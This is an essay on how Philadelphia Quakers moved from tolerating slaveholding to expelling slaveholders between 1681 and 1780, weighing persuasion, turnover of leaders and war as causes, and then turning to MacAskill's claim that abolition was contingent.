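# Quaker Abolitionists and the End of Quaker Slaveholding as Evidence on Moral Change

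## How Philadelphia Quakers came to forbid slaveholding, 1681–1780

The Society of Friends, or Quakers, is a Protestant movement that began in England in the middle of the seventeenth century. It had no fixed creed and no ordained clergy. Quakers believe that every person carries a divine presence, the Inner Light, and any member could speak in worship when moved by it. In 1681 the English Crown granted Pennsylvania to the Quaker William Penn, and Friends on the New Jersey side of the Delaware River held their first general meeting at Burlington. Some Quaker settlers bought slaves, and their meetings allowed it, but a hundred years later the same meetings were expelling members who refused to free the people they held.

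The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), used this reversal to argue that the legal abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that it could well have failed to happen if particular people had acted differently. How strongly the Quaker case supports his argument depends first on what happened and in what order.

Slavery began in Pennsylvania soon after the colony was founded. In 1684 the ship *Isabella* brought 150 Africans to Philadelphia, and residents bought them within days. The next year, Penn told his steward to buy slaves rather than indentured servants, whose terms ran out. Many Philadelphia Friends had come from Barbados, where thousands of Quakers lived in the 1670s. Nearly all of those Quakers owned slaves, according to the historian Katharine Gerbner's *Slavery in the Quaker World* in Friends Journal.

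George Fox, the movement's leading founder, had visited Barbados in 1671 and urged owners to bring their slaves to worship, treat them mildly and free them after a term of years, which one letter from the time put at thirty. He did not condemn slavery itself. Frost argues in *George Fox's Ambiguous Anti-slavery Legacy* that this omission mattered later because slaveholders could quote Fox as easily as their critics could.

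### How a meeting reached a decision

Quakers governed themselves through three levels of business meetings, according to the glossary of the digital archive Quakers & Slavery. Monthly meetings did the routine work of managing membership, approving marriages and enforcing discipline. They sent representatives to a quarterly meeting for their district. Above the quarterly meetings was the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which made the rules for Quakers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. To learn whether Quakers were following those rules, the Yearly Meeting drew up "queries", questions that the lower meetings had to answer in writing.

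When a member broke a rule, other Friends visited and "laboured" with the offender, sometimes for years. If the offender did not sign an apology, the monthly meeting could disown them, which meant formally removing them from membership. A disowned Quaker could still attend worship but could no longer take part in the meeting's business.

Quaker meetings made decisions without voting. A clerk listened to the discussion and tried to write down a "sense of the meeting" that those present could accept. If a solid group of Friends could not accept a proposal, the old rule stood. Proposals passed from monthly meetings to quarterly meetings and then to the Yearly Meeting, so a single monthly meeting could keep its quarterly meeting from agreeing, and a divided quarterly meeting could keep the Yearly Meeting from agreeing. This procedure favoured those who wanted no change, and for seventy years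 it favoured the slaveholders, although most Pennsylvania Quakers owned no slaves.

### Cautions without penalties, 1688–1730

In April 1688 four German and Dutch Friends at Germantown, near Philadelphia, signed a protest against what they called "the traffik of men-body". The National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* (2025) reproduces it in full. The four began with Europeans' terror of being captured at sea by Turkish slavers, and asked how Christians who bought Africans were any better. They applied the golden rule to people of every colour. They argued that whoever buys stolen people shares in the theft, that whoever sells a wife away from her husband drives both into adultery, and that a colony that offered liberty of conscience ought to offer "liberty of ye body" too. Their hardest question for pacifists was whether Quaker masters would take up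 the sword against slaves who revolted. They also asked whether the slaves did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their owners had to keep them enslaved.

The monthly meeting found the matter "so weighty that we think it not Expedient for us to meddle with it" and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which also thought it too weighty and passed it to the Yearly Meeting. The Yearly Meeting declined to give "a positive judgment", saying that slavery concerned many other places too.

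The paper then disappeared. In 1843 Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, an official history built from the minutes, reported that Friends had searched for it several times and feared it was lost. It was found the next year, went missing again and was found once more in 2005, according to Mueller's *Protest, 1688*. So although it is the most famous document in this history, probably few of the people who eventually changed the rule had read it.

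In 1693 the followers of George Keith became the first body of Quakers to condemn slavery together. The Yearly Meeting had disowned Keith, a theologian, the year before in a bitter schism, and Frost suspects that conservative Friends hoped his name would discredit the cause. But the cause was not fully discredited, and in 1696 several more papers on slavery came before the Yearly Meeting. One was by Cadwalader Morgan, a Welsh minister who had wanted a labourer and asked his friends whether to buy a slave. They gave him contradictory advice, and he concluded that he had "no freedom" to do it. The Yearly Meeting responded with its first official step, advising Friends to "be careful not to encourage the bringing in of any more negroes" and telling owners to take their slaves to meetings and keep them from loose living. The advice carried no penalty, and slaveholders could accept it. Frost calls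 it a compromise.

For the next thirty years most of the pressure came from Chester, the district south-west of Philadelphia. In 1711 Chester Friends complained about members who bought imported slaves. The Yearly Meeting repeated its advice of 1696, added that merchants should ask their correspondents to send no more slaves, and asked the London Yearly Meeting for guidance. When Chester raised the matter again in 1715, the Yearly Meeting told monthly meetings to deal with importers and advise them to stop. But it restrained the critics at least as much, instructing Friends in the same minute to refrain from "judging or reflecting on one another" over the keeping of slaves, in public or in private. In 1716, after another appeal from Chester, the Yearly Meeting asked Friends to avoid buying newly imported slaves, for the sake of members whom the practice offended. The clerk added that this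 was "only caution and not censure".

In 1729 Chester proposed that, because the discipline stopped Friends from importing slaves, it should also stop them from buying slaves whom others had imported. The Yearly Meeting put off its decision for a year and asked the local meetings what they thought. Two New Jersey quarters, Shrewsbury and Gloucester-Salem, supported Chester. In a third, Burlington, the monthly meeting at Chesterfield opposed any change, so neither Burlington nor the Yearly Meeting could reach agreement. In 1730 the Yearly Meeting settled for the opinion that Friends "ought to be very cautious" about such purchases. It asked monthly meetings to admonish those who made them, but set no further penalty.

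This caution had some effect. Haddonfield's monthly meetings reported in 1738 that their members mostly avoided buying and selling slaves, and from 1743 every meeting received a regular query about whether Friends were importing slaves or buying imported ones. But members still broke no rule by keeping slaves they already owned or had inherited.

### The Overseers of the Press and Benjamin Lay

A Friend who lost the argument in a meeting could not simply publish it, because a committee of the Yearly Meeting, the Overseers of the Press, had to approve Quaker writings first. Frost found that around 1700 every Overseer was wealthy and politically prominent, and that at least one of the three then living owned slaves. In 1699 the meeting of ministers, which also read manuscripts, stopped a paper by William Southeby, a known opponent of slavery. Two years later the Overseers reprinted Fox's Barbados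 sermon. Frost thinks they chose it because it would appeal to everyone, since it hinted that freeing slaves would please God but did not criticize owning them. Slavery then went unmentioned in the Yearly Meeting's minutes for about a decade.

The committee's later membership looks worse. *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that at least five of the seven Overseers were enslavers by the 1740s, and that the Overseers had screened manuscripts for anything likely to cause contention since 1718. It argues that biblical cases against slavery were strong enough early on, but that organized power kept them from circulating. The number of enslavers on the committee fits that argument but doesn't prove it, because a committee instructed to avoid contention would have rejected an attack on fellow Quakers whoever its members were.

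Benjamin Lay bypassed the committee. Born in 1682 to Quaker parents in Essex, he was a dwarf who worked as a shepherd, glover and sailor, and lived for a time as a merchant in Barbados. Colchester Friends disowned him twice for disrupting worship, but another meeting there took him back before he sailed for Pennsylvania in 1732. He spent his later years in a cave at Abington, outside Philadelphia, where he made his own clothes and ate no meat. Marcus Rediker's biography, *The Fearless Benjamin Lay* (2017), introduced him to many readers, and two reviews by historians of Quakerism help separate what is well supported from what is conjecture.

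Lay protested against slaveholding in ways that other Friends could not politely ignore. Healey (2018), reviewing *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, lists some of these performances. Lay smashed tobacco pipes in the ministers' gallery. He pretended to kidnap a neighbour's child so that the parents, who owned a young slave, would feel what that slave's parents felt. At the 1738 Yearly Meeting in Burlington, he prophesied that God would shed the blood of those who enslaved their fellow creatures. As he spoke, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out Bible that hid a bladder of red pokeberry juice, spattering the Friends around him.

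Lay also wrote a book of some 57,000 words, *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*. Benjamin Franklin printed it in 1738, though the title page is dated 1737. As the title says, Lay held that slave-keepers had abandoned Christianity, whatever they professed. He blamed ministers above all, because others followed their example, and he put the line "The Leaders of the People cause them to Err" on the title page. Angell, in another review of *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, picks out a passage in which a minister calls a slave to saddle his horse so that he can go and preach liberty to the captives, while thinking, "but I'll keep thee in Bondage nevertheless, help thy self if thee can." Lay thought Quakers who owned no slaves kept quiet because they liked being welcome at rich men's tables. He walked out of a breakfast when he learned that the man serving it was a slave.

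The leadership responded quickly. Friends placed a notice against the book in the *Pennsylvania Gazette* three times. John Kinsey, who was clerk of the Yearly Meeting, Speaker of the colonial Assembly and almost certainly a slaveholder, signed the minute disavowing it. Lay also lost his membership. The stated reason, which had nothing to do with slavery, was that Colchester Friends should never have given him the certificate he needed to transfer to Pennsylvania. Angell's review dates this disownment to 1737 in one place and 1738 in another. Both dates may refer to the same winter, because the English year began on 25 March until 1752, so clerks wrote "1737" for what is now early 1738. Lay continued to attend worship and interrupt it after he was disowned.

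Rediker traces Lay's radicalism to early Quaker dissidents such as James Nayler and, outside Quakerism, to the ancient Cynics and others. Angell thinks this account is badly incomplete. Lay recommends dozens of Quaker authors in his book, but not Nayler, and he relies most on Fox and Penn, the two most respectable names in Pennsylvania. If Angell is right, and the reading lists are decent evidence of Lay's influences, then Lay was less of an outsider in his ideas than in his manners, and he was contesting the slaveholders' claim to their own founders. Healey admires Rediker's book more than Angell does, but objects that some of Rediker's connections go beyond the evidence, and that most Quakers who became abolitionists were of middling status, which fits poorly with an account in which abolitionism began among the poor.

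It is hard to establish whether Lay persuaded anybody. Benjamin Rush, the Philadelphia physician who wrote a sketch of him in 1790, thought gentler reformers would not have managed what Lay did. But the Yearly Meeting's own historians, writing in 1843, did not mention him in their account of the 1730s.

### John Woolman and the rulings of 1754 and 1758

John Woolman, born in 1720 in Burlington County, New Jersey, agreed with Lay about slavery, but he was courteous where Lay was confrontational, which made him harder for slaveowning hosts to turn away. In 1742 his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, felt miserable, and told both the seller and the buyer that he believed slave-keeping was inconsistent with Christianity. Afterwards he refused to draw up wills that bequeathed slaves. His journal describes an injured neighbour who, after talking with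 him, agreed to free the slave he had meant to leave to a child. Woolman then finished the will. When he stayed with slaveowners on his travels, he paid either the slaves or their owner for the work the slaves did for him. Later he gave up sugar, rum and dyed cloth because of the labour used to produce them.

Woolman drafted an essay, *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes*, in 1746, after a journey through the southern colonies, but held it back. In 1750 his dying father pressed him to submit it to the Overseers of the Press, and in 1754 he did. Kaharas's *1754* recounts that the essay came out that year and circulated more widely than any earlier antislavery essay by a Friend. By then Kinsey had died, and younger men more open to the case against slavery were moving into the leadership.

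In September 1754 Philadelphia Yearly Meeting itself took up the argument in *An Epistle of Caution and Advice*, which Philadelphia Friends had proposed. The 1843 compilers supposed that the schoolteacher Anthony Benezet wrote it, while a modern editor of Woolman's journal credits Woolman. Kaharas points out that Woolman neither sat on the drafting committee nor signed the epistle, and that he represented Burlington, whereas Benezet came with the Philadelphia delegation. This makes Benezet slightly more likely to be the author.

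The epistle added no new penalty, but it condemned slaveholding as a whole. Three of its arguments were already in the Germantown protest of 1688: Friends should do as they would be done by, owners broke up marriages, and buyers shared in the theft of people. Its new arguments were that living in ease on the labour of people "whom violence and cruelty have put in our power" was unjust as well as unchristian, and that buying any slave, even one born in the colony, encouraged further imports and therefore man-stealing. But the core of the case had changed little in the sixty-six years since three levels of meeting declined to act on it. In 1754 the highest of them printed it and sent it to every member.

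An enforceable rule followed in 1758. Quakers had given up control of the Pennsylvania government two years earlier, when war broke out on the frontier, and many saw the war as God's judgement. Some members had bought slaves that summer. At the Yearly Meeting, several speakers wanted to leave existing offenders alone, or to wait until God opened a way. Woolman then said of the slaves that "their cries have reached the ears of the Most High", and that "It is not a time for delay." Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958), a bicentenary tribute, presents this speech as ending the delay at once. But the minute shows that the meeting had received "accounts and proposals" from several quarters before anyone spoke, so the demand for a stricter rule had already come up through the lower meetings.

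The ruling urged owners to free their slaves and provide for them, and it named Woolman and three others to visit slaveholders at home and persuade them. Any Friend who went on importing, buying or selling slaves could no longer sit in business meetings, hold any office in the Society or contribute money to it. This was a humiliation for families used to running the meeting, but offenders remained Quakers, and owners who neither bought nor sold slaves faced only a visit. When Lay, by then seventy-six, heard the news, he said that he could die in peace, and he died the following February.

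### The bans of 1774 and 1776

The visits went on for years, and from 1767 the lower meetings reported on them regularly. By 1774 Quakers in the region had more or less stopped dealing in slaves, with few disownments. Friends in Philadelphia and Bucks County then asked for a stricter rule, and a committee of thirty-four drafted one.

Under the 1774 rule, members who imported, bought or sold slaves, gave them away into continued bondage, or accepted them as gifts faced disownment unless they did whatever the monthly meeting thought necessary to restore those people's liberty. Young slaves were to serve no longer than white apprentices. Members who simply kept their slaves for gain were now barred from serving the Society, and monthly meetings were to send their cases to the next Yearly Meeting. The committee also warned Friends against hiring other people's slaves and against acting as executors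 of estates that included slaves.

Two years later the Yearly Meeting made refusal to free slaves grounds for disownment. Monthly meetings were to try once more to persuade every slaveholder, and then to disown, or "testify their disunion" with, any member who still refused to sign papers of manumission (the legal act of freeing a slave) for children as well as adults. The American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery* also includes orders from the same week of September 1776 for Friends to leave public office and to pay no fines in place of military service. The ban on slaveholding was part of a general withdrawal from worldly affairs at the start of the Revolution. According to the 1843 compilation, New England Friends had made slaveholding a disownable offence five or six years earlier.

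The meetings enforced the ban patiently and, in the end, thoroughly. Philadelphia Monthly Meeting disowned seven members for holding slaves in 1778 and one in 1779, while many more signed manumissions; by 1783 it reported that no members held slaves. At Middletown, in Bucks County, four members refused to comply and the meeting disowned three of them. The committees could not resolve every case. A Friend near Salem, New Jersey, had sold two girls for such long terms that they were little better off than slaves, and though he came to regret it, only one of the girls is known to have gained her freedom. The last meeting minute to mention members still holding slaves dates from 1781.

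Some meetings went on to ask what owners owed for past labour. In 1779 a committee at New Garden, Pennsylvania, reviewed the case of Caesar. His master had freed him about sixteen years earlier on condition that he put aside £3 a year in case he fell ill. The committee found that the £42 he had saved was his own. It added £5 for each of the nine years he had worked as a slave after the age of twenty-one, and the master's heirs agreed to pay.

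### Reading the minutes

These records show when each rule was made, which meetings pushed for it and which resisted, and, almost word for word, what they argued. They are much poorer evidence of why anyone gave way. A clerk wrote down the conclusion that Friends could accept and left out who had spoken against it, how many they were and what had moved them. The minute of 1776 records "great unanimity", but also that many members were still refusing to free their slaves. In 1738, the year Benjamin Lay used a sword and pokeberry juice to protest against slaveholding, the Yearly Meeting recorded its satisfaction that Friends were giving so little offence over the importing of slaves.

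The reasons in the minutes are ones that Friends could respectably give in public. In 1758 the meeting asked members to set aside "views of self-interest", so self-interest was clearly a concern, but nobody recorded whom it influenced or how. The reformers' own writings have a different bias. Woolman recorded the conversations that troubled him and the ones that went well, as any diarist might. The 1843 history was compiled in the hope that other slaveholders would follow the Quaker example, so its compilers had a reason to credit patient persuasion.

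The meeting's membership changed between 1688, when it shelved the protest, 1730, when it cautioned slave buyers, and 1758, when it punished them. Kinsey and his generation may have been losing the argument by the 1750s, or their influence may have declined only because they were dying. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a list of who sat in the meetings and which of them owned slaves.

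## What counts of slaveholders show about why Quakers changed

In *Quakers and Slavery* (1985), the historian Jean Soderlund treats the Friends of Pennsylvania and New Jersey as a case study of how groups change their moral attitudes. She devotes one chapter to who controlled the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, and in two more she closely compares the local meetings of Shrewsbury, Chesterfield, Chester and Philadelphia.

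To estimate what share of Quaker leaders owned slaves in each period, a historian has to match names across two kinds of record. Meeting minutes name the clerks, representatives and committee members. Wills and estate inventories list a dead person's property, including any slaves.

The match between Quaker records and estate inventories is never complete. An inventory describes an estate at death, perhaps thirty years after its owner sat on a committee. A leader who freed all their slaves in middle age may therefore look like someone who never held any, and one who bought a slave late in life may look like a lifelong owner. Common names produce false matches. Poorer Friends often left no inventory, so slaveholding is easier to count among the wealthy leaders than among the membership as a whole.

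According to the figures usually repeated, about 70 percent of the Yearly Meeting's leaders owned slaves between 1681 and 1705, and about 10 percent did some seventy-five years later. A Happier World, a video channel, used these figures in a film about Benjamin Lay inspired by MacAskill's book. The film gives no source for them, doesn't define "leader", and doesn't include the number of people behind the percentages or any figures for the decades between, so both percentages are best treated as unconfirmed.

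The missing details matter because in a leadership of twenty, a single death can move the percentage by five points. The date of the later figure matters even more. Seventy-five years after 1681–1705 is 1756–1780, and for most of that time the Yearly Meeting's rules barred slave dealers, and later those who kept slaves for gain, from its leadership. So a low share of slaveholders among the leaders of 1775 would be partly a result of the change that people use it to explain.

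### How the same fall could happen in different ways

We can learn little from the two percentages alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose fourteen of a meeting's twenty leaders own slaves, and some years later only two of its twenty leaders do. The share has fallen from 70 to 10 percent. The cause could be persuasion, replacement (different people succeed the old leaders, and nobody changes their mind), or a mixture.

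| Invented history | Leaders who stay | Leaders who leave, and their successors | Drop from persuasion | Drop from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | All 20 stay; 12 of the 14 owners free their slaves | None | 12 | 0 |
| Replacement only | None | 14 owners and 6 non-owners leave; 2 owners and 18 non-owners join | 0 | 12 |
| Both | 10 stay, including 7 owners; 5 of the 7 free their slaves | 7 owners and 3 non-owners leave; 10 non-owners join | 5 | 7 |

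The general sum is:

Drop in owners = (staying leaders who give up slaveholding − staying leaders who take it up) + (owners who leave − owners who join).

In the mixed case this gives (5 − 0) + (7 − 0) = 12.

Over seventy-five years, though, almost no leader keeps a seat. Comparing the first period with the last therefore attributes the whole fall in slaveholding among leaders to replacement, even if some of them changed their minds about slavery. To detect persuasion among leaders, a historian has to follow the same people over shorter intervals, so figures for the middle decades are important.

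Even then the sum can mislead. A young Friend might inherit two slaves, read Woolman, free them and only later join a committee. The sum counts that Friend as a replacement, although Woolman's writing persuaded the Friend to free the slaves.

The number of slaveholders in a meeting could also fall because Friends expelled them. Fussell (2022), in *Black Resistance in the Ending of Quaker Slaveholding in Virginia and Maryland*, recounts that Friends in those two colonies began in 1756 to discipline members for racing, gambling and drinking. These were pastimes of the slaveholding gentry, and Fussell thinks the campaign weakened slaveholders' position in the meetings. In June 1756, Friends at Deer Creek, Maryland, disowned James Lee Jr. for betting on a race and swearing. His expulsion lowered the share of slaveholders among Deer Creek Friends without freeing anyone, and he still held people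 in slavery seven years later.

### The deaths of Jordan and Kinsey

Two of Lay's opponents in Philadelphia died before the Yearly Meeting changed course. Robert Jordan Jr., who had moved there from Virginia in 1731, died in 1742, and John Kinsey died in 1750. Fussell names both among the slaveholding leaders whose decline helped end Quaker slaveholding.

In the invented meeting, replacing two owners with two non-owners would lower the share of owners only from 70 to 60 percent. But Quakers did not decide by majority vote, and Kinsey was the clerk, so his death could have mattered much more than the loss of one ordinary member out of twenty.

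The Overseers of the Press are a better place to look for this effect because they were a small committee with a specific power. Slaveholders had dominated the committee in the 1740s, but by 1754 Anthony Benezet was among the Overseers who approved Woolman's essay, according to Fussell. Turnover probably helps explain why the essay was published when it was, but it does not explain why Woolman had drafted it eight years earlier or why so many Friends were ready to agree with it.

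A leader's death shortly before a new rule is weak evidence that he had been holding it back, because elderly leaders die every few years and almost any new rule will come soon after one of these deaths. Fussell notes, for example, that John Hanbury, a London merchant who traded slaves to Virginia, died in 1758, three years before London Yearly Meeting acted against slave trading. Maryland provides somewhat better evidence. The slave trader Samuel Galloway appears to have used his influence there to bring about the two-year delay in the Yearly Meeting's condemnation of the trade.

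### Ordinary members and local meetings

Quaker leaders were much more likely to own slaves than the people around them. Fewer than 7 percent of Philadelphia families owned slaves between 1682 and 1705, according to Friends Journal's *Slavery in Pennsylvania*. If the popular figure is right, the share among Yearly Meeting leaders in those years was about ten times as high. The comparison is rough because the 7 percent figure covers Philadelphia families of every religion, while the leaders were Quakers from two colonies.

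Still, most Friends had no slaves to give up under a ban. They needed persuading to discipline their richer and more powerful neighbours, which some local meetings were willing to do decades before others. In the debate of 1729–30, Shrewsbury supported a stricter rule and Chesterfield blocked one, although both were in New Jersey. An average for the whole Yearly Meeting hides such differences.

The best local evidence of persuasion comes from Northampton Township, where Woolman lived. Of six slaveholders who died there in the 1740s, four freed at least one person. One of the four was probably Woolman's grandfather, Henry Burr, whose 1742 will freed a woman named Maria and left her a cow, some chickens, furniture and household goods. Woolman witnessed the will, and his father was its executor.

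With only six people in the sample, one different decision would move the result by seventeen percentage points. An owner who freed someone by will kept the benefit of that person's labour while alive, and the heirs bore the loss. But New Jersey law required a bond of £200 for a manumission, against £30 in Pennsylvania, so freeing someone still involved a substantial financial commitment.

The timing is hard to explain by replacement alone, because Kinsey was still clerk throughout the decade. It also fits Soderlund's finding, credited to her by Healey, that antislavery feeling emerged in the 1730s and 1740s, earlier than the usual date of the 1750s. Woolman's neighbours were freeing people before he published anything.

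Trends in slaveholding differed by wealth. Sottile reports in a student article, *The Act of Manumission*, that slaveholding among upper-class Philadelphians fell from 60 to 50 percent between 1730 and 1750. Among craftsmen and others of middling wealth, it rose from under 36 to over 70 percent in the two decades before the Seven Years' War, which reached the Pennsylvania frontier in the mid-1750s. Sottile argues that reformers aimed their appeals at rich Friends, who could afford to free their slaves, and that a craftsman with a single slave had more to lose.

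This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Sottile's table of wills from just before the bans does not separate Quakers from others, so it cannot show what Quaker craftsmen did. The article also claims that a shrinking supply of slaves lowered their price, when a smaller supply should normally raise it. It is still a useful warning that the leadership could have been giving up slaves while humbler Philadelphians were acquiring them.

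### Religious renewal and the Seven Years' War

In the mid-1750s a movement against moral decline spread among Friends in Ireland, England and North America. The war then forced Pennsylvania's Quaker politicians to choose between their seats in the Assembly and their pacifism. Sottile argues that once the politicians had given up their seats, the meeting was the last place where wealthy Friends had influence, and that these Friends gave up slave trading to keep that influence. By this account, reform helped Friends set themselves apart from other Pennsylvanians after they had lost control of the colony.

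The 1758 rule fits part of this argument well, since it took that influence away from slave dealers. But a rich Friend who did not buy or sell slaves could keep his slaves and his influence until 1774, so the loss of the Assembly explains the retreat from slave dealing better than it explains manumission. The war also came too late to have started the change, since the Northampton manumissions were under way in the 1740s and the Yearly Meeting condemned slaveholding in 1754. The war more likely gave the reformers a chance to enforce a view that many Friends already held.

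The Yearly Meeting punished slave dealing just as the war was increasing the demand for slave labour, so economic pressure worked against the change. The army was enlisting white servants, and the Philadelphia merchant Thomas Willing concluded that "we must make more general use of slaves."

According to Fussell, five other Yearly Meetings also made slaveholding a disownable offence: New England by 1772, New York in 1776, Maryland in 1778, North Carolina in 1783 and Virginia in 1784. If the deaths of a few Philadelphia leaders had been the main cause, it would be odd for five bodies with different leaders to follow the same course within about a dozen years, whereas religious renewal and war affected all of them.

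These six cases are not independent, however, because ministers travelled between the meetings, and London and Philadelphia sent out letters condemning slavery. The southern meetings, where slavery was more deeply rooted, acted last, but some of Virginia's delay may be due to a state law that prevented individual owners from freeing slaves until 1782.

### How much Friends had to give up

The Delaware Valley depended much less on slave labour than the plantation colonies did. In 1745, enslaved people made up 6.3 percent of the population in Burlington County, New Jersey, compared with 7.5 percent in the colony as a whole. Philadelphia had 1,682 enslaved people in 1770 (10.7 percent of the population) and 1,394 in 1775 (7.5 percent).

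This made a ban affordable, but it cannot explain why Quakers in particular adopted one. Anglicans and Presbyterians in the same counties faced the same labour market, yet neither church expelled its slaveholders.

Friends' response to Woolman's other major cause suggests that how much they stood to lose mattered a great deal. By 1763 he had concluded that English colonists, including Friends, had wrongly pushed the Lenape off their land, and he connected this to the rum trade and to slavery. He made the argument in his journal and in an essay, "A Plea for the Poor". Philadelphia Friends eventually accepted his case against slavery but started no comparable effort to return land. Only a minority of Quaker families owned slaves, but nearly all lived on former Lenape land.

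A weakness of the comparison is that Woolman apparently made no serious attempt to publish the essay. It did not receive Quaker permission for publication until 1793, twenty-one years after his death, so Friends never had to accept or reject his argument about land.

### Barbados, where the argument failed

Barbados had many of the same conditions as Pennsylvania, but its Quakers never turned against slavery as a body. Gerbner writes in Friends Journal that the island had so many Friends in the 1670s that people called it the "Nursery of Truth". George Fox had advised freeing slaves eventually. William Edmundson, an Irish minister who returned to the island in 1675, went further and denounced slavery as contrary to Quaker beliefs. Yet fewer than 10 percent of Quaker slaveholders there arranged in their wills to free anyone, according to Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom*.

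The colony's rulers made it hard for Friends to act on such advice. Frost recounts that Fox had to assure them that Quakers were not teaching slaves to rebel. In 1676 the island's assembly made it illegal to bring slaves to Quaker meetings, and the authorities fined Friends and restricted them in other ways. Lewis Morris, a Quaker planter, left partly because of this treatment and took sixty slaves with him to his estates in New York and East New Jersey.

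Friends controlled Pennsylvania's government until 1756, so no hostile outside authority could shut down their debate over slaveholding. Friends restricted the debate themselves, but critics could still raise the issue in their meetings year after year.

The comparison between Barbados and Pennsylvania cannot show whether freedom to argue made the difference, because the two places also differed in other ways. The sugar economy of Barbados rested on an enslaved majority, and nearly all Quakers there owned slaves, so the island had no large body of non-owning Friends who could press the owners as Friends in Chester did in Pennsylvania. The comparison is good evidence that Quaker belief, even with some respected critics of slavery, was not enough to end Quaker slaveholding.

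The Delaware Valley may also have been different from the start. New Jersey's Concessions of 1665 offered settlers extra land for bringing servants or slaves. When Quakers drafted the founding constitution of West New Jersey in 1676–77, they kept the offer for servants but left out slaves. They also considered limiting slavery to eight years but did not adopt the limit.

By contrast, Quakers in Britain's *Reparation Working Group Document in Advance for Yearly Meeting* (2026) reports that West Jersey's proprietors allotted land according to the number of enslaved Africans who would work it. The working group, which is examining British Friends' part in slavery and colonialism, cites the proprietors' founding documents and later minutes. The wording of the 1676–77 constitution does not support the claim, although the later minutes might. The founders' omission is therefore only suggestive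 evidence of early opposition to slavery.

### Obedience to the rule, and life after manumission

Counting rules can mislead as badly as counting leaders. In 1761 London Yearly Meeting decided that Friends involved in the slave economy should lose their membership, thirteen years before Philadelphia threatened slave traders with disownment. But many Friends ignored the decision, including Lancaster Monthly Meeting, according to Quakers in Britain. Lancaster was a slave-trading port, and a researcher quoted in Quakers in Britain's *Enslavement* found that eighteen Quaker merchants and two Quaker women there were directly involved in the trade. Some of them also owned people on plantations.

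Philadelphia's monthly meetings enforced their ban on slaveholding, and because the alternative was expulsion, a manumission signed after 1776 is poor evidence that the owner's mind had changed. Some owners had come to believe that slavery was wrong, while others presumably complied to remain Quakers, and a count of slaveholders can't distinguish between them.

Soderlund also argues that the reformers succeeded only after diluting their goals to win wider support, and that they left the later antislavery movement a gradual, paternalistic and segregationist model. The order of the rules fits the first claim, since the Yearly Meeting penalized slave dealing in 1758 but did not expel owners who would not free their slaves until 1776. With expulsion, however, the reformers won what had been a radical demand in Lay's day, and their lasting compromise was over what freed people would receive.

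Freed people did not receive equality within the Society. When local Friends refused a Black couple the meeting house for a Quaker wedding, Woolman held it in his own home. Many freed people and their children spent years in indentured service to secure food and shelter, according to Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project*. Later relations were mixed. Crabtree (2016), reviewing *Quakers and Abolition*, describes Christopher Densmore's research on free Black communities in Chester County, Pennsylvania, and Greenwich Township, New Jersey. Some Friends there took great risks to protect their Black neighbours from slave catchers, and many supported Black education. Their neighbours still felt condescended to and resented that Quakers kept them at a distance.

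## MacAskill's argument that abolition was contingent

By 1783 Philadelphia Friends no longer held slaves, but they were a tiny minority of Americans, and slavery was still legal across most of the Americas. In chapter 3 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that a small group of Quakers helped start the campaign that eventually made slavery illegal everywhere, and that without such a campaign it might still be legal today. The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

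1. Slavery was widespread for thousands of years.
2. No earlier slave society produced a lasting campaign to end it.
3. The British campaign, which did last, grew partly from a small group of Quakers.
4. Economic change alone would not have ended slavery.
5. So abolition might not have happened.

Few historians would dispute that slavery was widespread. In the online endnotes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill estimates that 10 to 20 percent of people in many farming societies were enslaved. He counts as slavery any arrangement in which people are so unfree that others treat them as property in important ways, whether or not the law recognizes it. He excludes serfdom and indentured service.

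Rulers had occasionally abolished slavery before, but for their own purposes. Wang Mang, a minister who seized power in China, did so in AD 17 to weaken the landowning families. The Mughal emperor Akbar freed slaves in the sixteenth century, apparently because he was losing taxpayers and his officers were making captives their private followers. Enslaved people themselves had always resisted. MacAskill acknowledges this, but he quotes his main source, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), which says that "the causes of slave resistance do not seem particularly mysterious." Both find it harder to explain why people who benefited from slavery attacked it.

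MacAskill begins his account of the Quakers' role with Benjamin Lay and points to the fall in slaveholding among Friends. In his notes, he credits the figures to Soderlund and warns that they cover only Quakers who left records. The percentages in the film about Lay therefore probably come from her too. The evidence that Lay influenced later reformers is thin. MacAskill relies on Rediker's judgement that Woolman was "in all likelihood" there when Lay stabbed his Bible, but Woolman's presence would not show that Lay persuaded him.

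MacAskill rejects the view, which goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. British colonies were growing more than half the world's sugar just before Parliament banned the slave trade. After emancipation, the price of sugar in Britain rose by about 50 percent. Parliament paid slaveowners £20 million in compensation, or 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending. These figures are good evidence that Britain gave up something valuable, but they don't rule out that machines would eventually have made slavery pointless. MacAskill replies that machine harvesting of cotton became common in the American South only after the Second World War, and that many slaves did work that industry did not threaten, such as banking and management in ancient Greece.

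Even if all four premises are true, abolition could still have been inevitable, because something besides economics might have caused it. The historian David Eltis thinks liberal ideas made it very likely, because once people in north-western Europe believed in equal rights, consistency pushed them towards opposing slavery. MacAskill replies that societies can tolerate moral inconsistency for a very long time. For example, the United States drafted almost two million men for the Vietnam War, and Parchman Farm, a Mississippi prison, made convicts pick cotton under threat of whipping and ended its worst practices only in the 1970s.

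MacAskill also says that if antislavery movements had arisen independently in several countries, this would be strong evidence for Eltis's view. France is the obvious candidate, but Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting the campaigner Thomas Clarkson. France abolished slavery in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. The test is fair in principle but hard for any country to pass, because once Britain had a famous campaign, a neighbour's campaign could hardly be independent of it.

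### Later, elsewhere or never

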